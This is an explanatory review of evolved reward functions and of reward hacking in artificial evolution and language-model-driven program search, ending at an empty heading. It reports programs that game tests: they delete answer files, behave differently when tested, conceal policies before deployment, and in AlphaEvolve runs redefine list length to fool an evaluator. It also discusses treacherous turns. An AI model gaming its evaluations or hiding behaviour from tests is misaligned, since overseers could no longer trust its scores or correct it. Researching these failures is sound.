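One might expect evolution to favour agents whose reward is fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set up the problem in a way that lets one check. Take a learning agent, a set *R* of reward functions it could have, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function *F* that scores a whole life. The optimal reward function is

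*r*<sup>∗</sup> = arg max<sub>*r* ∈ *R*</sub> E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of one life, in which the agent learns from *r* in a randomly drawn environment. The agent tries to maximise *r*, and *F* serves only to compare one reward function with another. If *R* includes a reward that simply pays out fitness as it accrues, the optimal reward can never do worse than that one. It can do much better, because the agent has to learn, and it may have little time or poor equipment for learning.

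The time an agent has to learn affects which rewards selection favours. For example, a forager might be able to gather berries worth 1 unit of fitness a day from birth, or catch fish worth 3 units a day after 60 days of practice in which it catches nothing. In a life of 80 days, berries yield 80 units and fishing yields 3 × 20 = 60. In a life of 200 days, berries yield 200 and fishing yields 420. The two are equal in a life of 90 days. A young forager doesn't know how long it will live or how long the practice will take, but selection acts on the results of many whole lives. In a short-lived species, it can favour foragers that find fish unrewarding, even though a day's catch is worth more than a day's berries. In a long-lived species, it can favour foragers that find berries unpleasant, because a forager that enjoyed them might never practise long enough to catch its first fish.

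*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later article by the same group (Singh, Lewis and colleagues), gives an example of a poorly equipped agent. A simulated bird moves around a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird predicts what each action will lead to by counting what followed it before, and always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. But it notices a worm only when standing on it, and its predictions don't take into account where it has already looked.

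If eating is the only rewarding event and the bird finds its first worm in the top corridor, its counts predict reward only there, so it goes back. No worm can appear in that corridor until the bird has eaten one elsewhere. After 100 more visits without finding a worm, the estimated chance based on its counts is still 1 in 101 there, compared with zero for the other corridors, so the bird keeps returning.

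| Reward function | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness as reward) | 1.1 |
| No reward (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The best reward function gives 0.147 for having just eaten and adds 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*), where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it hasn't taken in that situation for 100 steps therefore adds 0.98, nearly seven times the reward for eating a worm. A bird with this reward function keeps visiting the corridors and eats about 376 times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating.

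The extra reward doesn't help a bird that can plan far enough ahead. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested birds that could see the worm from anywhere but differed in how many steps ahead they planned. Reaching a worm took a plan of at most eight steps. The reward for neglected actions helped birds that planned fewer steps than that, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning did, but it didn't help birds that planned eight. Sorg and colleagues also ran the version with hidden worms for longer. A bird that kept track of where it had looked ate 0.115 worms per step, while a bird with the best reward but no such memory ate 0.075, so the reward made up for only part of the missing memory.

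Singh and colleagues cite a related conclusion by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best to maximise its expected number of descendants directly, but one without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex.

### Thirst and play

The same approach can produce a reward for something that doesn't directly increase fitness. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. All those that beat the best reward based only on food gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry but not thirsty. The best size for this thirst penalty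 was 0.04, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. When the penalty was much larger, agents drank so much that they ate too little.

A second experiment hid food in boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening a box as well as eating. This was especially useful when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Agents with the best reward function opened boxes anyway, so they had already learned where to go when food appeared, while agents rewarded only for food still had to learn that boxes were worth opening. Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for an animal's drive to explore or play for its own sake, and Singh and colleagues argue that it differs from hunger only in how indirectly it contributes to reproductive success.

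In both experiments, the reward captured what was the same in every environment, such as the need for water, while learning dealt with what varied, such as where the water was. The researchers found these rewards by testing every candidate on a list, so the results show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether mutation and inheritance would arrive at them.

### Rewards that evolved through birth and death

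*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) evolved the evaluations that creatures learned from in a simulated world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scored the creature's current situation, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network controlled movement, and learning changed its weights to make a movement more likely if the score rose afterwards. There was no fitness function; creatures reproduced if they gathered enough energy and died if they starved or met a predator.

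Populations with both learning and evolution survived longer than populations with only one of them. Ackley and Littman then followed one successful population far beyond the planned end of the experiment. Early on, the creatures inherited a favourable evaluation of plants and learned to approach them. Later they inherited the tendency to approach plants, as the Baldwin effect would predict. After that, a creature with a bad evaluation network could still behave well from birth, so selection no longer removed harmful mutations in the evaluations. The population eventually died out.

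This was one population, so it doesn't show how often shielding happens. But the mechanism is general, because selection can keep a reward in line with fitness only while differences in the reward affect how many offspring agents have.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, evolved rewards with modern reinforcement learning. Their agents need energy to live longer and have more children. The first generation has random reward functions, and each child inherits its parent's reward function with mutations. As expected, a positive reward for food evolved. The reward for motor action, which uses up energy, became slightly negative in some cases, discouraging wasted effort, and strongly positive in others. Kanagawa and Doya found the positive reward for motor action surprising because it can make agents too active to forage efficiently.

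One possible explanation is that restless agents also find more food, so a taste for movement does less harm than it seems to. Whatever the reason, the same rules of birth and death produced agents with opposite rewards for the same thing. When the researchers added poor and poisonous food, the rewards for the less important foods evolved erratically, while the reward for normal food remained stable. This fits the shielding explanation, since selection acts only weakly on a reward for something that rarely affects survival.

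### Population-based training

Engineers have used the two-level arrangement to train much larger agents. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and from time to time the program replaces a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changes the copy's settings. The copy includes the stronger agent's learned weights, so these agents pass on what they learn, unlike those in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

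In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used this method to train agents to play Capture the Flag, a first-person video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The researchers wanted the agents to win, but it is hard to tell from the result of a five-minute game which of several thousand actions helped. Each agent therefore learned from its own internal reward, which assigned values to events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The program evolved these values, along with settings such as the learning rate, in a population of 30 agents. If the program estimated that an agent had less than a 70 per cent chance of beating another, it could replace the weaker of the two with a modified copy of the stronger.

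 In effect, reward values spread when the agents that learned from them won games.

After about 450,000 games each, the agents beat strong human players on maps that neither side had seen. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, they reached about 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong humans and 1,050 for average ones. The result shows that the arrangement scales to a demanding game, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the learning settings also evolved and the agents had a new network design.

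### Shared genes as a reward

Instead of letting a reward evolve, researchers can base it on a definition of fitness from evolutionary theory. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) uses inclusive fitness. Each agent has a string of genes that serve only as a label. Its reward from an encounter is its own payoff plus *h* times the other agent's payoff, where *h* is the share of genes the two have in common.

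In the experiment, 64 agents, one for every string of six two-valued genes, played the prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives the other *b*. Agents could recognise individual opponents but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate when *h*, the fraction of genes they shared with an opponent, was greater than *c*/*b*, the same condition as Hamilton's rule for the spread of helping in biology. If *b* is twice *c*, for example, an agent should cooperate with those that share at least four of its six genes, which is 22 of the 64, counting itself. Without the shared-gene reward, all the agents defected.

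In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart but mostly met others with the same genes. Cooperation was again more common with the shared-gene reward, and it increased as contact between groups became rarer.

These experiments show that simple learners can learn by trial and error to behave as Hamilton's rule predicts. The agreement with the rule follows from how the researchers wrote the reward. Nothing evolved, since the genes never changed and no agent reproduced. Rosseau and colleagues propose a world with births, deaths and mutation as future work. The worm experiment is a reason for caution about that step, because a reward equal to fitness may work badly for a limited learner when food and mates are hard to find.

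### Reward functions planned by a language model

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve rewards without any outside measure of fitness. Each individual in their population pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy beats random behaviour and scores at least as well on its own reward as any other policy does. If a policy trained to run also jumps higher than the policy trained to jump, the jumping reward disappears.

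A language model called the Planner then reviews the survivors and their scores, chooses how many offspring to create, picks up to three parents for each, and describes the change to make. A second model, the Mutator, writes the new reward program. The number of offspring therefore depends on the Planner's output as well as on a rule.

For a simulated two-legged runner, one description specified a backward gallop, and the resulting policy learned to do it stably. Other rewards led to crawling and jumping on the spot. In a card game with no set goal, rewards progressed from ones for putting cards in ascending order to ones for patterns that involved prime numbers. At one point a versatile policy beat several specialists on their own rewards and eliminated them. The Planner's later offspring restored the variety.

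Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with one that mutated the surviving rewards without a Planner and one that wrote new rewards without using parents. To test whether the evolved behaviours were useful, they took 15 policies from each system and trained another policy to switch among them on ten new card tasks.

| Source of the 15 policies | Final diversity of behaviour | Win rate on new tasks |
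|---|---|---|
| Planner and Mutator | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Mutator only | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| New rewards without parents | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The win rates are against policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes, twice as long as the switching policy was trained. They are better evidence than the diversity scores, which each system computed with its own rewards. But each system was run only three times, and the systems used different amounts of computation.

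The survival rule favours rewards that an agent can learn quickly and that require behaviour unlike the rest of the population's, regardless of whether anyone would want that behaviour. The rule suits a search for varied skills in a simulator, but Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside simulation, automatically generated objectives could lead to unintended goals and would need human approval.

### When reward and fitness come apart

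An agent of this kind pursues its evolved reward even when doing so no longer raises its fitness. Pursuing the reward raised fitness in the environments where it evolved, but only to the extent that selection acted on the connection. The usual human example is a liking for sugar.

Suppose we move the bird with the best reward in the worm experiment to a grid where each new worm appears in the same place as the last. Staying there and eating at every step would give the highest possible fitness. But a repeated action has no novelty for the bird, so each step spent eating gives a reward of only 0.147. A tour on which it repeats each action only every ten steps gives 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89 per step, six times as much. The bird would therefore keep leaving an endless supply of food. More learning would not help, because it would make the bird better at earning this same reward, which stays fixed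 for life.

Selection could correct the reward over later generations if the new conditions lasted and suitable mutations arose. The bird rewarded only for worms, which did badly in the original grid, would now leave more offspring.

High fitness in the original environment is also weak evidence of which reward an agent has. Kanagawa and Doya's agents survived with opposite rewards for movement, and Ackley and Littman's creatures did well for a time with evaluations that no longer mattered. In the original grid, a bird that values novelty tours the corridors and eats hundreds of worms, and so does a bird that values only worms but remembers where it has looked. An experimenter could tell them apart by putting an endless supply of worms in one corridor and watching which bird stayed.

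## Reports of evolved agents exploiting their fitness function

Reward hacking in artificial evolution happens when agents score well in ways that defeat the purpose of the fitness function. Most of the evidence for it comes from researchers' reports about their own experiments.

### Karl Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each genotype described a body and a control network that turned sensor signals into forces at the joints. Sims typically bred 300 creatures at a time, kept the best-scoring fifth and gave the higher scorers among them more offspring. Within 50 to 100 generations, separate runs produced creatures with bodies and movements that nobody had designed. Some paddled or swam like water snakes, while others crawled like inchworms or followed a moving light.

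*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successes on video and links to outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses first-hand accounts from researchers to explain how these methods came about.

| Wanted | Scored | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or crawling | Average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, sometimes with a somersault | Let every body collapse before scoring starts |
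| Swimming | Distance covered per unit of time | Bodies that twitched small parts and shot through the water | Calculate motion more accurately |
| Jumping | Greatest height of the lowest body part | Bodies that knocked two of their own corners together and flew upwards | Correct the collision code |

When an upright pole falls over, its centre moves sideways by half its height. A 10-metre pole therefore averages half a metre per second over ten seconds, and a 20-metre pole averages twice that. Adding height raised the score more easily than coordinating several limbs. Sims fixed this by running each body without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, before timing it.

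The swimmers exploited an error in the simulator. Sims first calculated motion with Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. For a weight on a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, where *h* is the length of the step and *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. With 30 steps per second, the energy of a weight that swings once every ten seconds grows by 1.3 per cent each second, while the energy of one that swings once per second is multiplied by 3.6. Fast twitching therefore gave the creatures extra energy. Sims's published system uses a method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

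Changing the rules did not always stop an exploit completely. Sims also staged contests in which two creatures competed for a cube. To keep them from winning by falling onto it, he let their bodies settle first and made taller creatures start further back, but some still reached the cube by falling forward.

Peter Krcah also ran into this problem when he evolved jumping creatures. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high above the ground their initially lowest block rose. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before, which looked like a breakthrough. When he watched them, he saw that each was a heavy head on a long thin pole that kicked off and toppled head first, swinging its foot high into the air. Sims's jumping score used whichever part was lowest at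 each moment, so a toppling pole would have scored low.

### Gaps in the tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. Its users write tests, and its fitness function rewards a program for each test it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A complete test would also check that the output contains every number from the input.

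In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. The scoring software treated the missing files as a perfect match and gave every program the top score, so selection could no longer favor any of them. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working repairs in all these cases.

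The order of the test items can also reveal the answers. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which items were food and which were poison. Networks earned points for eating food and avoiding poison. The program randomly reassigned the items as food or poison for each lifetime, so no network could inherit the answers.

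At first, the high-scoring networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including which item was in front of them. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its previous response. In the published version, each day's four items appear in random order, so a network that eats every second item is right only half of the time.

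### A million points in an Atari game

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing their colours. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, using the game's points as the fitness score. In each round they tested 798 noisy variants of a parent network with 1.7 million weights, then used a weighted average of the best 50 as the next parent.

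One agent stopped progressing through the first level and instead repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent points. Another agent completed the first level and kept hopping, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, and the agent's score rose to nearly a million without the game moving on to the next level. The previous record for a computer player was about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and they reported it without altering the game.

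Only one of three training runs at this setting produced such scores, and the resulting network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games. Its mean score of about 263,000 therefore poorly describes its typical game. The exploit usually failed after a slightly different start, but this does not test Qiu and colleagues' argument that evolution strategies tend to avoid fragile exploits, because their argument concerns changes to the network's weights, which the test did not vary.

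Published accounts of the first trick disagree. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life and earned enough points to get it back, which would be within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a bug kept the game from counting the lost life.

### Better solutions than expected

An unexpected solution can also be a good one. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. Their quality-diversity algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

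The elbow walk, like the falling towers, satisfied the formula in a way the researchers hadn't foreseen. But it also served their purpose, because they wanted a variety of gaits for a robot that might lose the use of some of its legs.

The score alone is not enough to determine whether a surprising solution is an exploit. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for forwarding a selected input signal, and some solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers suspected a bug and tested every possible case, but all the outputs were correct. The evolved rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, which allowed a shorter solution. Testing every case is possible only when there are few cases.

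### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Charles Ofria wanted to study how Avida organisms evolve to tolerate mutations, so he tried to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) links this work to Wilke and colleagues' study of high mutation rates.

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's software paused the population, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Ofria expected replication rates to stop rising, and they did at first, but then they began to climb again.

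The test environment had always supplied the same input numbers for the computing tasks that earn extra processor time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the software measured no gain in speed and kept them. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors. Stopping did them little harm, since they rarely received those numbers outside the test. Once a lineage had this response, later mutations that made it replicate faster could also pass the test.

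Ofria told the story to Discover magazine in 2005, 13 years before the collection appeared. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested, while in the later one they stopped replicating. Either response would hide an increase in speed. Ofria described the organisms as deciding, "Let's play dead", but they didn't need to know that a test could delete them. The software removed fast mutants that behaved normally in the test and kept those that didn't, so the second kind spread.

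Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn the same way as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Some organisms had evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only sometimes.

If a task doubles an organism's speed and the organism performs it half the time, it has a 50 per cent chance of looking slow enough to pass the test, and afterwards its average speed is 1.5 times that of its parent. Because the software tested only new mutants, exact copies of an organism that had passed could spread without another test. Testing each mutant ten times and deleting it after any fast result would still let 1 in 1,024 of these mutants through, and a large population can produce many of them.

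Tracking replication rates along each lineage while the population was running finally solved the problem. The software immediately removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors, so a fast organism could no longer escape removal by behaving differently in a separate test.

Muehlhauser calls this a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well in a controlled environment and reveals its real aims once people can no longer stop it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI works out that good behaviour will get it released. Ofria's organisms were short programs that couldn't reason about their situation, so his case is evidence that selection can produce a similar pattern without any plan. It is little evidence of whether a more capable AI would form one.

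Neither account of Ofria's experiment gives the number of runs or the size of the increase in replication rates. Cicala and colleagues provide better-documented support from controlled experiments, in which self-copying programs also evolved to behave differently during tests.

### A simulation of tests and harmful beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) examines, entirely in simulation, what happens when developers repeatedly select AI models by their test results. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which raises or lowers the model's test score, and a true value, which represents the belief's effect on the world. A belief is "deceptive" if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

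A model with test score *F* becomes a parent with a probability proportional to e<sup>*βF*</sup>, where *β* sets the selection pressure. True value has no direct effect on reproduction. In the simplest version, signals and values follow bell curves with correlation *ρ*, and the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / 2π.

The share of deceptive beliefs is 25 per cent when signal and value are unrelated and 10 per cent when their correlation, *ρ*, is 0.8. Selection on a fixed test raised the share in the unrelated case to about 35 per cent, because it removed beliefs with negative signals whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection pressure made the populations settle sooner but hardly changed the final share, which stayed between 19 and 21 per cent.

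In later versions, beliefs come from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. The deceptive group has the same average signal as the benign one, so selecting for high test scores cannot reliably separate them. Eicher reports that when the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of beliefs at the start, the final deceptive share was 32 per cent. The real increase was probably smaller, because the final share counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including those from the neutral group, whose average value is barely above zero.

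Eicher then changed the tests and compared the results with those of a fixed test without mutation.

| Change | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that target common deceptive beliefs | No significant change | −0.060 |
| An evaluator that gets better at recognising true value | −0.101 | +0.048, not significant after correction |
| Both changes, plus mutation | No significant change | +0.122 |

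New questions alone increased the share of deceptive beliefs. The improving evaluator reduced it by 4.4 percentage points, and combining the two reduced it by 8.7. Even the combination probably left most of the deceptive beliefs in place, since their final share was 32 to 55 per cent in the three-group runs that varied the size of the deceptive group.

Eicher concludes that only the combination improved all three measures, but its effect on the test score was close to zero. He did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three changes were necessary. The improving evaluator also helps almost by definition, because the simulation represents improvement as a rising correlation between signal and value.

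Unlike Ofria's organisms, the simulated models cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour. Their deceptive beliefs are simply harmful traits that score well. The simulation shows how, under its assumptions, such traits can survive repeated testing, but it doesn't measure how common they are in real AI models.

### How often exploits occur

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 as the "greatest hits". Some of these describe unexpectedly good solutions or parallels with living things rather than exploits. The collection is good evidence that exploits happen in many kinds of system, and it often explains exactly how. It doesn't show how often they happen, because the editors selected for surprise and nobody counted the experiments without surprises.

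Other biases hide exploits. When researchers find one, they usually fix the problem, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. They may also overlook an exploit that earns only a moderate score. Krcah's jumpers attracted attention because they scored so high, and the food-and-poison networks did because they were so small.

The evidence is more systematic for program repair. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the reported repairs from GenProg and two other systems. Most of the repairs failed even on the inputs used to test them, but were accepted because the evaluation software had errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Some removed useful functions or created security vulnerabilities.

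Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. Kali found at least as many correct repairs as each of the earlier systems, so much of their apparent success required only deletion. GenProg's creators view their system more favourably in a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They value GenProg chiefly for showing that software can automatically produce useful repairs for non-trivial bugs. A few correct repairs are enough to show this, even if most of the others were wrong.

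Reinforcement learning produces the same kind of failure, as when Qiu and colleagues' policy-gradient runs ended in meaningless symbols. Lehman and colleagues therefore present their cases as relevant to reward design in AI generally.

The two approaches may still differ in how readily they produce agents that behave well only during a test. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's post quotes a summary by DeepMind researchers of experiments in small grid worlds. In one experiment, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before being deployed. Black-box optimisers, which include evolutionary algorithms, produced agents that behaved much like Bostrom's AI. In related grid worlds, black-box optimisation also produced agents that concealed their policies, while Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, did not.

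## Systems in use: evolving programs and agents with language models

Random edits to source code mostly produce programs that don't run, so researchers now often have a large language model write the mutations. The genotype is the source code of a program, or the instructions and tools of an AI agent, and the model reads it and uses it to propose a change. The model can also read a description of the task, the scores of earlier versions and their error messages. Selection still depends on an automatic score.

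When a language model writes the mutations, it is harder to tell what selection contributes. The second term of the Price equation covers changes during transmission, and blind mutation usually makes it small or negative. A language model can make it large and positive, so scores may rise even if the program picks parents at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a donation game for ten generations. The better half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The newcomers wrote their own strategies, so the models' tendencies could have caused both trends. A control without selection can separate the effect of these tendencies from that of selection.

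The evolved wall-avoiding robot never received its score, but in these systems the language model that writes the mutations usually receives the program's score and an instruction to improve it. Part of the system therefore represents the goal, even if the evolved program doesn't.

### AlphaEvolve's cycle

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

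1. It draws a parent program from a database, together with other programs that serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing changes.
3. A language model writes edits, each consisting of a block of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child, usually on small or easy tests first, so that it can drop poor programs early.
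6. The child and its scores go into the database.

In one example, the parent program trains an image classifier. The language model flags that the network has only three blocks of layers, proposes six, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. A random mutation would be very unlikely to make these changes together.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Its database preserves diversity by combining a quality-diversity algorithm with "islands", subpopulations that evolve separately. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve evolves files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of proposals, so scoring each one can take about 100 hours of computation.

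Novikov and colleagues also tested a version that always showed the model the original program, so improvements could not accumulate. With equal computation, this version did worse on both problems they tried, averaged over three runs. Building on earlier programs therefore helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because a system that built on randomly chosen earlier programs would also accumulate changes.

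### New mathematical constructions

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. It improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication schemes by gradient descent, rather than evolving the schemes directly. The changes to that program took 15 mutations.

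Novikov and colleagues used a similar two-level arrangement on more than 50 other mathematical problems. Each evolved program received the best construction so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of the problems and beat it in about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

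These results are unusually strong evidence because they can be checked independently. Anyone can verify the 593 spheres by calculating distances. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator a fitness function, and in such problems this function measures exactly what the mathematicians want, and luck doesn't affect the score. The approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

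### Google's own computers

Google's data centres constantly assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processor is idle wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. If the job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

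| Machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven fit | 0.2 | 0.8 | −5.25 |
| Even fit | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| Even fit, much free space | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. The two ratios lower the score of a machine on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. Novikov and colleagues evolved the formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on newer ones. After deployment, measurements across Google's machines showed that the formula recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The team preferred it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read it.

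AlphaEvolve also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. The engineers tested this change on the half of the input sizes that they had kept out of the evolutionary search.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the AlphaEvolve system had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. It took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the data written to storage per requested write by 20 per cent. Outside computing infrastructure, it reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent and produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. On a problem in running electricity grids, it raised the share of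 cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. Two months later, Beyer (2026) announced its general release to Google Cloud customers in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

Savings measured on working machines are better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score. But Google is reporting on its own product, and it has selected the successes and doesn't report how many attempts failed. It also seldom says what engineers could have achieved with the same effort and an ordinary search. There is a partial comparison in one case, where AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit and standard design software later found the same saving independently.

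### What the mutations change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, an outside group (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded and examined 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, of four other systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants. Edits that made a program more efficient or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score, but the models proposed them less often.

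Informed variation can repeat itself. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was also short, with a median of six steps for the mathematical tasks and four for the programming contests, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to the best program.

Pelleriti and colleagues then rescored the contest programs on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning their programs improved on the visible tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 although its visible score had risen.

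### Reward hacks in mathematicians' experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The researchers collected interviews, messages and records of more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians found new results and published several papers, but reward hacking was a frequent problem. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

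AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but it controls what its programs submit for evaluation. In one experiment, it defined a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". If an evaluator measures a solution by the length of a list, such a program can report any length. Random mutation would hardly ever produce this trick, but a language model can redefine a list. Informed variation therefore makes both exploits and good solutions easier to find.

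An automated critic, a language model, checked each experiment before it started. Its prompt listed exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered, and it was effective at spotting those, but new ones still commonly appeared during the runs. The mathematicians dealt with them by starting with short runs, looking at pictures of the solutions, closing the loophole and starting again. Bäuerle and colleagues, who work for the company that built both systems, do not report how often hacks occurred or how often the critic caught them, so the study does not show how much the critic reduced them.

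Some experiments failed because the score gave too little guidance. One mathematician wanted a construction that used as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. Solutions with a certain number were easy to find, but when AlphaEvolve tried to use fewer, the score did not show whether a failed attempt was close. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit while heavily penalizing incomplete constructions. Similarly, in Avida, the hardest function never evolved unless simpler ones were also rewarded.

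### Agents that rewrite their own code

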